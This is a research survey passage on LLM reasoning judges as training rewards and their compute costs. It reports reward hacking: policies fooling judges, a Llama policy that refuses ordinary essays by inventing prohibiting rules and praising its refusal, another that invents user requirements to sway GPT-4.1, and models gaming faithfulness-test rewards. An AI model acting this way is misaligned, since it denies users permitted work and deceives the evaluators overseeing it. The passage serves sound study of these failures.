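A convincing test would edit a trained judge's reasoning at several points. Researchers could stop the judge just before its verdict and reverse one finding, for example by changing "A never names the product" to "A names the product in every ad". If the finding matters, the judge should become more likely to choose A, and reversing the findings it called important should have the largest effect. Rewording a finding without changing its meaning should have no effect. Researchers could also replace the reasoning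 with neutral filler. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide when to intervene, used this control to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its format.

Editing the rationale tests only the judge's stated reasons, and the edited text may be unlike anything the judge would write. The researchers should therefore change the responses too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by adding the claimed feature to the lower-scoring response, removing it from the higher-scoring one, and scoring both again. In the ad example, the researchers would add the name "Tips" to response A. The complaint about the name should then disappear from the rationale, and the judge's preference for B should weaken. If the complaint disappears but the preference stays just as strong across many pairs, the complaint was true but didn't cause the verdict.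 Swapping irrelevant labels would help catch causes that the rationale never mentions.

Some tests alter a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *CRoS* (2026) found that models can exploit these tests when they are used as training rewards. When a model was rewarded for changing its answer after part of its reasoning was cut, it learned to leave useful information out. Its answers then depended more on guessing, so they changed easily whatever was cut. Rewarding a model for changing its answer when someone inserted mistakes into its reasoning made it explore less and correct itself less often. These tests are therefore safer for checking a judge after training than for training it.

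## Do reasoning judges hold up when a model is trained against them?

Most accuracy figures so far come from fixed sets of responses, whereas a policy in training moves toward whatever the judge scores highly, including kinds of response that are new to the judge. Malik and colleagues had found earlier that scalar reward models with quite different benchmark scores can produce equally good policies. Two studies from 2026 trained policies against reasoning judges, with conflicting results.

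### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead

Suppose a judge gives scores from 0 to 9 and badly overrates one strange kind of response, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. A test set of 700 responses has about an even chance of containing none, but a policy that writes thousands of responses at each training step will produce several. If one of them gets a 9 while the other seven responses in its GRPO group get a 6, its advantage is +2.65 and theirs are −0.38. The update makes the strange response more likely, so it turns up in more groups at the next step and can eventually dominate the policy's output, even if the error was too rare to affect the judge's measured accuracy.

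It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. Raychev and colleagues show this for online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the other. Let $\Delta$ be how much the policy favors the better response over the worse one, in log-probability, compared with a frozen reference model. The loss is $-\log \text{sigmoid}(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge is right and $-\log \text{sigmoid}(-\beta\Delta)$ if it is wrong, where $\beta$ is a constant. The gradients of the two losses differ by

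$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta \, \nabla \Delta$$

A wrong verdict does little harm if the two responses are almost identical, because $\nabla \Delta$ is close to zero, but it can push the policy far in the wrong direction if they are very different. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train very different policies. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results but didn't measure it.

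### Problems with known answers

The effect is easiest to see in mathematics, where a program can check whether the policy is really improving. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school problems against judges that saw no reference answer and replied only "Yes" or "No". The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters over 150 steps.

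| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A policy this small didn't improve detectably even when the reward came from the correct answers, so the judges don't fully explain its lack of progress. But a larger policy gained 5.4 points with those rewards and didn't improve detectably with any judge. In one answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

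A judge's accuracy on fixed answers still roughly predicted how much it would be fooled. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start were usually fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). But two judges from different families started out about equally accurate on the same policy's answers, and one later accepted 99 percent of its wrong answers while the other accepted 91 percent.

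The evidence on simple ways of making a judge reason is discouraging, although a judge that redid the addition would have caught the 31. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models against their own verdicts, with reasoning suppressed. The pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent while true accuracy stayed at 20 percent. Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't solve the problem, and a panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 percent of the errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that even judges with a reference answer often accepted responses with no real content. Adding targeted examples to a judge's training data nearly eliminated these errors.

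### The Meta and Yale experiment

Most requests have no correct answer to check against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore treated the scores of a stronger model, the *reference evaluator*, as the truth. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to score responses to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores.

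The judges without reasoning learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first imitated the reference evaluator's reasoning as well as its scores. GRPO then rewarded them for a score $\hat{s}$ close to the reference evaluator's score $s$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

A score that is off by one earns 0.99, and one that is off by three earns 0.89. This stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly, and the share of unusable outputs fell from 5–10 percent to less than 1 percent.

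The team used each judge to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. To get finer-grained rewards, they averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The training judge and the reference evaluator then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

The judges without reasoning all failed. Policies trained against them earned higher and higher scores from the training judge, in most cases reaching the maximum of 9, while the reference evaluator's scores eventually fell. With a larger judge, the reference evaluator's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the fall either.

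Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving on the reference evaluator's scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better than its counterpart without reasoning, but policies trained against it also declined in the end. LatentRM beat a scalar model as a training reward after only 100 steps, too few to show how either would do in a run as long as these.

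For each judge, the table compares agreement with the reference evaluator on fixed responses (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) to the result of training policies against that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference evaluator's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
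| 8B, reasoning by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, imitated the reference evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, imitated the reference evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the reference evaluator on fixed responses barely predicted the quality of policies trained against it. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the evaluator more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the evaluator scored the policies trained against it far lower. Giving the larger judge rubrics written by the evaluator raised its agreement above that of every reasoning judge, but policies trained against it still failed.

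### How the policies earned their high scores

Liu and colleagues found that their most successful policy, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, had stopped helping users. When asked for an ordinary essay, it refused, invented a rule prohibiting the request, and added text praising its own refusal. All 100 responses the team inspected followed this pattern. The reference evaluator treated the invented rule as valid in its reasoning and gave such responses high scores. The team had already put warnings about manipulation in the judge's prompt, and several more attempts to block this behavior also failed.

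The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each response with another model's in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing part, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1 percent on the hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies did less well on the benchmark.

A smaller experiment with pairwise judges gave a similar result. The reasoning judge agreed with the reference evaluator on 94.8 percent of fixed pairs, and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0 percent. Only training against the reasoning judge produced a policy that the reference evaluator rated highly. This policy scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, about level with o3. It, too, relied on deception. For example, it added requirements that the user had never stated and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as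 the user's own and mark down the other response for not meeting them.

So the reasoning judges held up only by the reference evaluator's standard. A person who asked for an essay would have been no better off with the policies trained against these judges than with the ones the reference evaluator rated poorly.

These results also weaken other evidence from Arena-Hard. *CE-RM* (2026), for instance, used a 4-billion-parameter generative reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and with extra sampling the policy outscored Qwen3-14B on that benchmark. The improvement may well be real, but a higher score from a language model isn't enough to show it without a person reading the responses.

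### What the reasoning contributed

Two further tests suggest that reasoning alone didn't produce the high scores. The judges trained only by reinforcement learning (the third and fourth rows of the table above) also reasoned before scoring, but they had never seen the reference evaluator's reasoning. Policies trained against them went wrong in much the same way as policies trained against judges that didn't reason. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference evaluator's reasoning is essential.

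The other test varied how long the judge reasoned. The team ran the reference evaluator at low, medium and high reasoning effort and trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate each version.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge showed the most reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially when training started from Qwen2.5, and the high-effort judge produced the best on average. Longer reasoning seems to help, but the reference evaluator always scored the policies at high effort, which is the process the high-effort judge had imitated. The other judges had imitated a shortened version of it.

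A judge trained to imitate the reference evaluator's reasoning probably also learns its weaknesses, so a response that fools the judge tends to fool the reference evaluator too. A judge trained any other way has different weaknesses, and when a policy exploits those, the reference evaluator's scores fall. This would explain both the high scores and the deception that produced them, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

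### Creative writing with a different reference evaluator

The study by Raychev and colleagues, published in October 2026, had the opposite result. Its reference evaluator was a Qwen3-32B model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes was labeled better. The evaluator gave its verdicts without reasoning and agreed with held-out votes 79 percent of the time. Those verdicts were the labels for the judges described earlier. The judges that reasoned were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size.

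The team then trained policies with online DPO for about 460 steps. Each judge compared two new stories per prompt in both orders, and the trainer dropped the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. Every ten steps, the team saved some of the policy's stories for the reference evaluator to compare, and converted the results to Elo ratings. A 100-point Elo lead means an expected win rate of 64 percent.

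| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the gap excludes zero. The intervals cover uncertainty in the comparisons but not variation between training runs, because each figure comes from only one run per judge.

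The team also compared these judges with untrained ones, using a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges of the same size. With trained judges, the policy's rating peaked at 961 under the answer-only judge and 803 under the reasoning judge. With untrained judges, it peaked at 476 under the answer-only judge and 542 under the reasoning judge, so reasoning was a handicap only when the judges were trained. These ratings come from a separate fit, so they don't match the table exactly.

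The policy trained with the reasoning judge also lost much of what it had gained. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972. By then it was slightly behind the policy trained with the untrained reasoning judge. Across all eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. Under a reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130, perhaps because larger policies find the judge's weaknesses sooner.

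Extra GRPO training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy on fixed pairs from 79.2 percent at 250 steps to 82.3 percent at 300, but the 250-step judge trained a better policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the judge may learn reasoning that gives the right verdicts on its training data but fails on the policy's new stories. They didn't test this explanation, though it fits the evidence that rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasoning worse.

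Making the judge larger was a more dependable improvement. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best answer-only judge was the largest, at 14 billion parameters, but among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

### How far to trust the Elo ratings

A high rating in this study doesn't necessarily mean good writing. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories from the best policy trained against the answer-only judge began with the same line.

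Raychev and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best policies from two of the settings, using 40 prompts per setting. The answer-only judge's policy won 42 of the 80 comparisons (52.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 63 percent), a result they call inconclusive.

In Qwen3-235B's comparisons, the answer-only policy won 17 of 40 (42.5 percent) with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 (62.5 percent) with 14-billion-parameter judges. The Elo gaps in the table imply win rates of about 69 and 82 percent under the reference evaluator. The samples are small and the Elo gaps are uncertain, but at least part of the advantage probably depends on which model is judging. Qwen3-235B is hardly an independent check, since it belongs to the same model family and also gave its verdicts without reasoning.

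### Why the studies may disagree

In each study, the judges that trained the better policies reached their verdicts in the same way as the reference evaluator.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Reference evaluator | Reasons at length | Gives only a verdict |
| Training of answer-only judges | Imitation of scores | Imitation of verdicts |
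| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Policy training | GRPO on scores, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO on pairs, about 460 steps |
| Better judges for training policies | Reasoning | Answer-only, in 7 of 8 settings |

A judge that works like the reference evaluator may share more of its preferences on unusual responses, where the training labels give no guidance. A policy trained on that judge would then score well with the evaluator, whether or not people liked the result. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that, on unfamiliar stories, their answer-only judges and reference evaluator both fall back on preferences from the original Qwen3 models, but they have no direct evidence for this.

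The format of the verdict can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' judges trained only by reinforcement learning used the same format as the reference evaluator and still failed. Those judges are also the most similar to Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, which had no reasoning to imitate because their reference evaluator didn't write any. In both studies, reinforcement learning on verdicts produced judges that did well on fixed responses but worked poorly as rewards. The studies seem to conflict because only Liu and colleagues also tested judges that had imitated the reference evaluator's reasoning.

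Training method is a second complication, as it was for the accuracy figures. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in Elo could come from GRPO rather than the reasoning. The studies also differ in their tasks and their methods for turning verdicts into rewards.

A crossed experiment with human raters could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two reference evaluators from the same base model on the same human preferences, one to reason before its verdict and the other to give only a verdict. Both would label the same responses. On each set of labels, researchers would train one reasoning judge and one answer-only judge, using the same reinforcement learning method for all four, and then use each judge to train several policies. A fifth judge, trained to imitate the reasoning evaluator's written reasoning, would show what imitation adds. Human raters would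 compare the policies' responses at training steps chosen in advance, without knowing which judge had trained which policy.

If the published results come from a match between the judge's format and the reference evaluator's, each evaluator should favor policies trained with judges that share its format, and people should show no such pattern. If reasoning itself makes a better reward, people should prefer policies trained with reasoning judges, regardless of which evaluator supplied the labels.

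Replacing the people with a stronger model would be cheaper but less reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this to measure reward hacking. Every 20 steps, it grades the policy with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and checks whether the gap between their scores is growing. This would have caught the failures of the judges without reasoning in the Meta and Yale experiment, but not the invented rules, because the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family both gave those high scores.

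### Reasoning judges in released models

Developers already use reasoning judges to train models they release. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. In one stage of its training, the judge is a version of Qwen3-235B-Thinking that was further trained on human preferences. The model being trained writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares every pair. For each pair, it reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them.

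Several features of this stage limit the opportunity for reward hacking. It lasts only about 30 steps, and a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Shorter responses earn a bonus, but only if their quality is high enough. The judge is also much larger than the policy, which helped in Raychev and colleagues' experiments with answer-only judges.

In a separate test, 160 steps of this kind of training raised the model's Arena-Hard-V2 score from 71.5 to 80.7 on hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.2 on creative writing. Most of the gain came in the first 100 steps, and the score on hard prompts then fell by a point. The finished model scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing. The deceptive Llama policy trained with a pairwise judge had scored 86.2 and 90.8, so these scores alone can't rule out reward hacking. The finished model's 82.9 on IFBench, which checks whether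 responses follow precise instructions, is more reassuring, because a model that refused ordinary requests would fail it.

*Step 3.5 Flash* describes more direct precautions. StepFun's reasoning judge outputs its confidence that a response is better than a fixed reference response, and the system converts this confidence into a win rate that serves as the reward. The system lowers the confidence for long responses so that the policy can't gain simply by writing more. Responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or the wrong language get a reward of zero, whatever the judge's confidence.

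StepFun also tries to improve the judge's reasoning. During the judge's training, a second model called MetaRM looks for correct preferences that rest on flawed logic and reduces the judge's reward for them. (This is a different model from the MetaRM in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.) In a test of 200 steps of reinforcement learning, using the judge trained with MetaRM gave results 0.5 to 3 percent better on every benchmark than using the judge trained without it. The gain is modest, but it suggests that better reasoning can make a judge more useful as a reward as well as easier to check. Neither StepFun nor NVIDIA reports training the same policy with an answer-only judge, so their results show that reasoning judges can work in practice, but not that they work because of the reasoning.

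## What does reasoning cost, and when is it worth it?

NVIDIA's judge generates reasoning for all 120 pairs among 16 responses to a single prompt, while a scalar model would need only 16 short passes. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on what else it could be used for.

### Counting the operations

Researchers usually measure computing cost in FLOPs (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token a language model reads or writes, it uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with $P$ parameters that processes $T$ tokens therefore needs roughly

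$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2PT$$

Suppose a judge with 8 billion parameters reads a prompt and response totaling 1,000 tokens. This takes $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}000 = 1.6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs. A scalar model is then done, but a judge that reasons must also generate the text of its reasoning.

| What the judge does | Tokens processed | FLOPs | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, then outputs a score | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1 |
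| Reads, then writes a 1,000-token rationale | 2,000 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 2 |
| Reads once, then writes 32 such rationales | 33,000 | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ | 33 |

The last row applies only if the system caches the prompt, which means storing the results of reading it and reusing them for every rationale. If the system reread the prompt each time, it would use 64 times as much compute as the scalar score.

The approximation leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the ones before it. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller formula that adds about $2dLT^2$ FLOPs for attention over $T$ tokens in a model with $L$ layers of width $d$. For a typical 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers of width 4,096), that is less than 2 percent extra at 1,000 tokens but about 26 percent at 16,000. Very long rationales therefore need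 somewhat more compute than an estimate proportional to their length would give.

### Why delay grows faster than FLOPs

By this count, writing 1,000 tokens takes as much computation as reading 1,000, but it takes far longer. A model reads all the tokens in a prompt at once, so the processor loads the weights from memory once and uses them on every token. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the processor must reload the weights for each one. The arithmetic units sit idle during these loads, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation when writing as when reading, and measurements in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) confirm that computing speed limits reading while memory speed limits writing.

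At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 8-billion-parameter judge take up 16 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and move about 3,350 gigabytes a second. Reading 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 16 milliseconds, and writing 1,000 takes at least 4.8 seconds, 300 times as long for the same number of FLOPs. The gap is similar for the 8-billion-parameter judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, which takes 0.12 seconds to give a verdict directly and 27 seconds after reasoning.

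Sampling several rationales at once adds much less delay than writing one long rationale. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models the time to write $y$ tokens in each of $B$ parallel texts, after a prompt of $x$ tokens, as

$$y\,(d + eB + fBx)$$

Here $d$ is mainly the time needed to load the weights, which all the texts share, and $e$ and $f$ are the extra time for each text. As long as $d$ dominates, writing 32 rationales in parallel takes little longer than writing one, although it needs 32 times the arithmetic. A single rationale 32 times as long would take at least 32 times as long to write. In Montgomery and colleagues' timings, a 32-billion-parameter model took 273 seconds to write one solution to a competition problem, 288 seconds for four, and 1,434 seconds for 32, so four took only slightly longer than one, but 32 took about five times as long. On a busy server, even a few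 extra texts take up room in the batch that other users' requests could have filled.

### Voting at the same budget

For problems with a short, definite answer, developers can use majority voting instead of a judge. Earlier papers compared generative verifiers with voting over the same number of solutions, without counting the compute used for verification. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the comparison at equal compute.

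They assumed that the same model solves and verifies. If a solution has $T$ tokens and a verification has $\lambda T$, then $S$ solutions with $V$ verifications each cost $2PT \times S(1 + \lambda V)$ FLOPs. Dividing by $2PT$, the cost of one solution, gives

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

Singhi and colleagues allowed verifications to be twice as long as solutions, so $\lambda = 2$. Eight solutions with 32 verifications each then take $8 \times (1 + 64) = 520$ units of compute, only 8 of them for generating solutions. The same compute could generate 520 solutions for voting. The formula ignores the compute needed to read each solution, but with caching that would add only about 8 units.

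In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and a copy of it, trained much as in *Generative Verifiers*, checked the solutions. With 32 verifications per solution, the verifier matched voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But when the compute for verification was included, voting was more accurate at low budgets, and the verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match it. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so the verifier did better at large enough budgets, but it needed 128 times the compute to gain 3.8 percent, or at most five of the 128 problems.

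Singhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and harder questions. In some cases, they prompted the solver to check its own solutions instead of training a verifier.

| Model and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Best reported gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times the compute |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
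| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double, at 256 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA science questions | Not given | 2.5%, at 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

The pattern is the same throughout, though the amount of compute needed varies a lot. QwQ-32B, the only model here trained to reason at length, needed the least compute for its gain, so verification may be a better use of compute with current models than the 8 and 128 in the headline result suggest. Better verifiers also reduce the compute needed. On MATH, the trained Llama verifier reached the same accuracy as the prompted one with up to 16 times less compute.

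Verification helps most on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority. On the hardest level of MATH, the verifier's relative gain over voting reached 30 percent. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows that voting can achieve little in such cases. On a set of hard science questions, voting over 64 answers raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 25 to 30 percent, but made a small Qwen model very slightly less accurate than it was with a single attempt.

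A developer who decides to pay for verification still has to split the budget. Singhi and colleagues found the best number of solutions and verifications at each budget $C$ and fitted power laws to the results:

$$S_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.57} \qquad V_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the budget, the number of solutions should grow 3.7-fold and the number of verifications per solution 2.5-fold. Across models, the exponent for solutions was 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for verifications. The exponents add up to nearly 1, as expected, because the cost is close to $\lambda SV$ when there are many verifications. *Generative Verifiers* mostly used 32 rationales per solution regardless of the number of solutions, which by this rule is too many when there are few solutions.

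### A cheap score added to the vote

In October 2025, Montgomery and colleagues tested a third option, which combines voting with a scalar verifier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar model to score solutions to mathematics problems, then used it on solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The simplest combination adds up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Another, *pessimistic verification*, averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty for having few supporters:

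$$\text{value}(a) = \bar{r}_a - \alpha \, \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the average score of the $n_a$ solutions that give answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of solutions, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose that among 32 solutions, one gives a unique answer and scores 0.99, while 15 agree on another answer and average 0.60. The penalties are 0.87 and 0.11, so the values are 0.12 and 0.49, and the shared answer is selected. Best-of-N selection would have chosen the unique answer.

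| Selection among 32 solutions | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Voting | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Highest scalar score | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Votes weighted by score | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 69.1 | 65.6 |

On AIME, the scalar verifier did worse than voting when used alone but improved the vote when combined with it. Scoring the 32 solutions took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, only 2 percent of the 2.0 × 10¹⁶ used to write them.

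The generative alternative was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes long rationales. Both Heimdall and the scalar verifier used pessimistic verification, so both benefited from the vote. Checking the 32 solutions once with Heimdall took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about 76 times as much as scalar scoring. Most of that gap comes from model size rather than reasoning, since Heimdall has about 20 times as many parameters. The difference in time was far larger. Heimdall took 57 minutes to check all 32 solutions twice, while the scalar verifier scored them in 1.66 seconds.

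Heimdall was most efficient with two checks per solution, but the scalar method was still more accurate at every total budget below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. By the paper's figures, that budget is enough for about 34 solutions with scalar scores, or for eight or nine solutions that Heimdall checks twice. Above it, extra solutions add little, and Heimdall becomes more accurate overall because it scores solutions better.

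The scalar method's leads at equal FLOPs, 6.1 percent at 5 × 10¹⁵ and 2.5 percent at 10¹⁶, are a fairer summary than the lead of up to 15.3 percent reported in the abstract. The larger figure comes from a time limit of 13.8 minutes, in which the generative method can write and check only one or two solutions while the scalar method can choose among 16. At 15.7 minutes, when the generative method can write and check four, the scalar method's lead drops to 2.8 percent.

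A more elaborate verifier didn't clearly beat voting either. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (November 2026), Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, has language models judge each step, and declines to answer if the chain fails. It wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for an ordinary solution, so they compared it with a vote over eight solutions that also declined when too few agreed. Each method answered 35 percent of a set of GPQA questions. The verifier was right on 87.6 percent of the questions it answered and the vote on 82.9 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points. The verifier also wasted much of its computation. In a diagnostic run with a weaker setup, 52 of 88 completed problems failed while a model was still rewriting the answer,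 before any judging began.

Unlike a vote, the verifier returns a checked argument. However, when external language models audited the accepted arguments, they approved only 61 to 68 percent of them, so a user couldn't rely on one without checking it again.

### When answers can't be counted

Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so a vote over programs doesn't work unless someone can run them on test cases. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose among solutions to such problems, using the model that wrote the solutions as the judge. They found that the model judged better when it compared two solutions than when it graded each alone, because when grading alone it tended to give high grades to plausible but wrong solutions.

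Comparing every pair would take a lot of compute, so the method makes only 16 to 48 comparisons for 16 solutions. It first gives every solution a minimum number of opponents. It then pairs solutions with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because comparing a strong solution with a weak one provides little information. In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and a win by 9 to 2 counts for more than a win by 6 to 5. On code and mathematics, the method beat grading each solution separately by up to 10 percent, and it stayed ahead when both used the same total number of model calls. However, each comparison takes somewhat more compute than a separate grading because the model has to read two solutions.

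### Reasoning only on uncertain cases

A system can save compute by skipping the rationale when the judge's verdict is reliable without one. The router in *Reasoning Is Not Free* learns from examples when to do this, but the judge's own uncertainty can also serve as the signal.

*Reason Only When Needed*, from April 2026, measures uncertainty by how much a model's sampled answers disagree. Its system, E-GRM, samples five quick answers in parallel. If at least four agree, it returns their answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning and uses a small scorer to choose the best. On MATH, 58 percent of problems needed no reasoning.

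| Version of E-GRM, on MATH | Accuracy | FLOPs (trillions) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only on disagreement | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |

These figures show savings of 33 percent in FLOPs and 35 percent in time, but the paper's text gives 49 and 62 percent. The 49 percent is how many more FLOPs the always-reasoning version uses (23.4/15.7 = 1.49), and no pair of figures in the table gives a 62 percent time saving. The test also seems to measure how well the model answers problems itself, so it is only indirect evidence about judging other models' responses.

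Agreement among samples shows that more computation is unlikely to change the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested a similar rule, which stops sampling early if the first few answers mostly agree. With one setting, the rule used an average of 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama instead of 64, with almost no change in accuracy. None of the 22 settings was meaningfully more accurate than voting with all 64 samples. E-GRM's gain of 3.2 points therefore needs another explanation. The paper suggests that reasoning at length about an easy problem gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

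*Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, first released in March 2026, uses the judge's first token to decide when to reason. The judge reads two responses, and its first token is a fast verdict, A or B. The system then checks two signs of confidence: the gap between the probabilities of A and B (0.15 if they are 0.55 and 0.40), and how little probability the judge gives to tokens that aren't verdicts. If both signs of confidence fall below their thresholds, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the judge has learned to treat as a cue to reason before deciding. The system reuses the cached prompt, so the fast attempt adds almost no computation.

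The table compares this hybrid with the same 8-billion-parameter judge made to reason every time.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, hybrid | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% | 27.1% |

The hybrid lost no accuracy on average, while the fast verdicts alone averaged only 77.6. But the savings nearly disappeared on JudgeBench, where most pairs are hard enough to need reasoning. A developer whose prompts resemble JudgeBench should expect to save little.

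Across the three benchmarks, the judge settled 39 percent of pairs with a fast verdict, and 3.8 percent of those verdicts were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected 64 of those 214 errors. Of all the errors that reasoning could fix, the thresholds sent 96 percent to the slow mode, so they are cautious.

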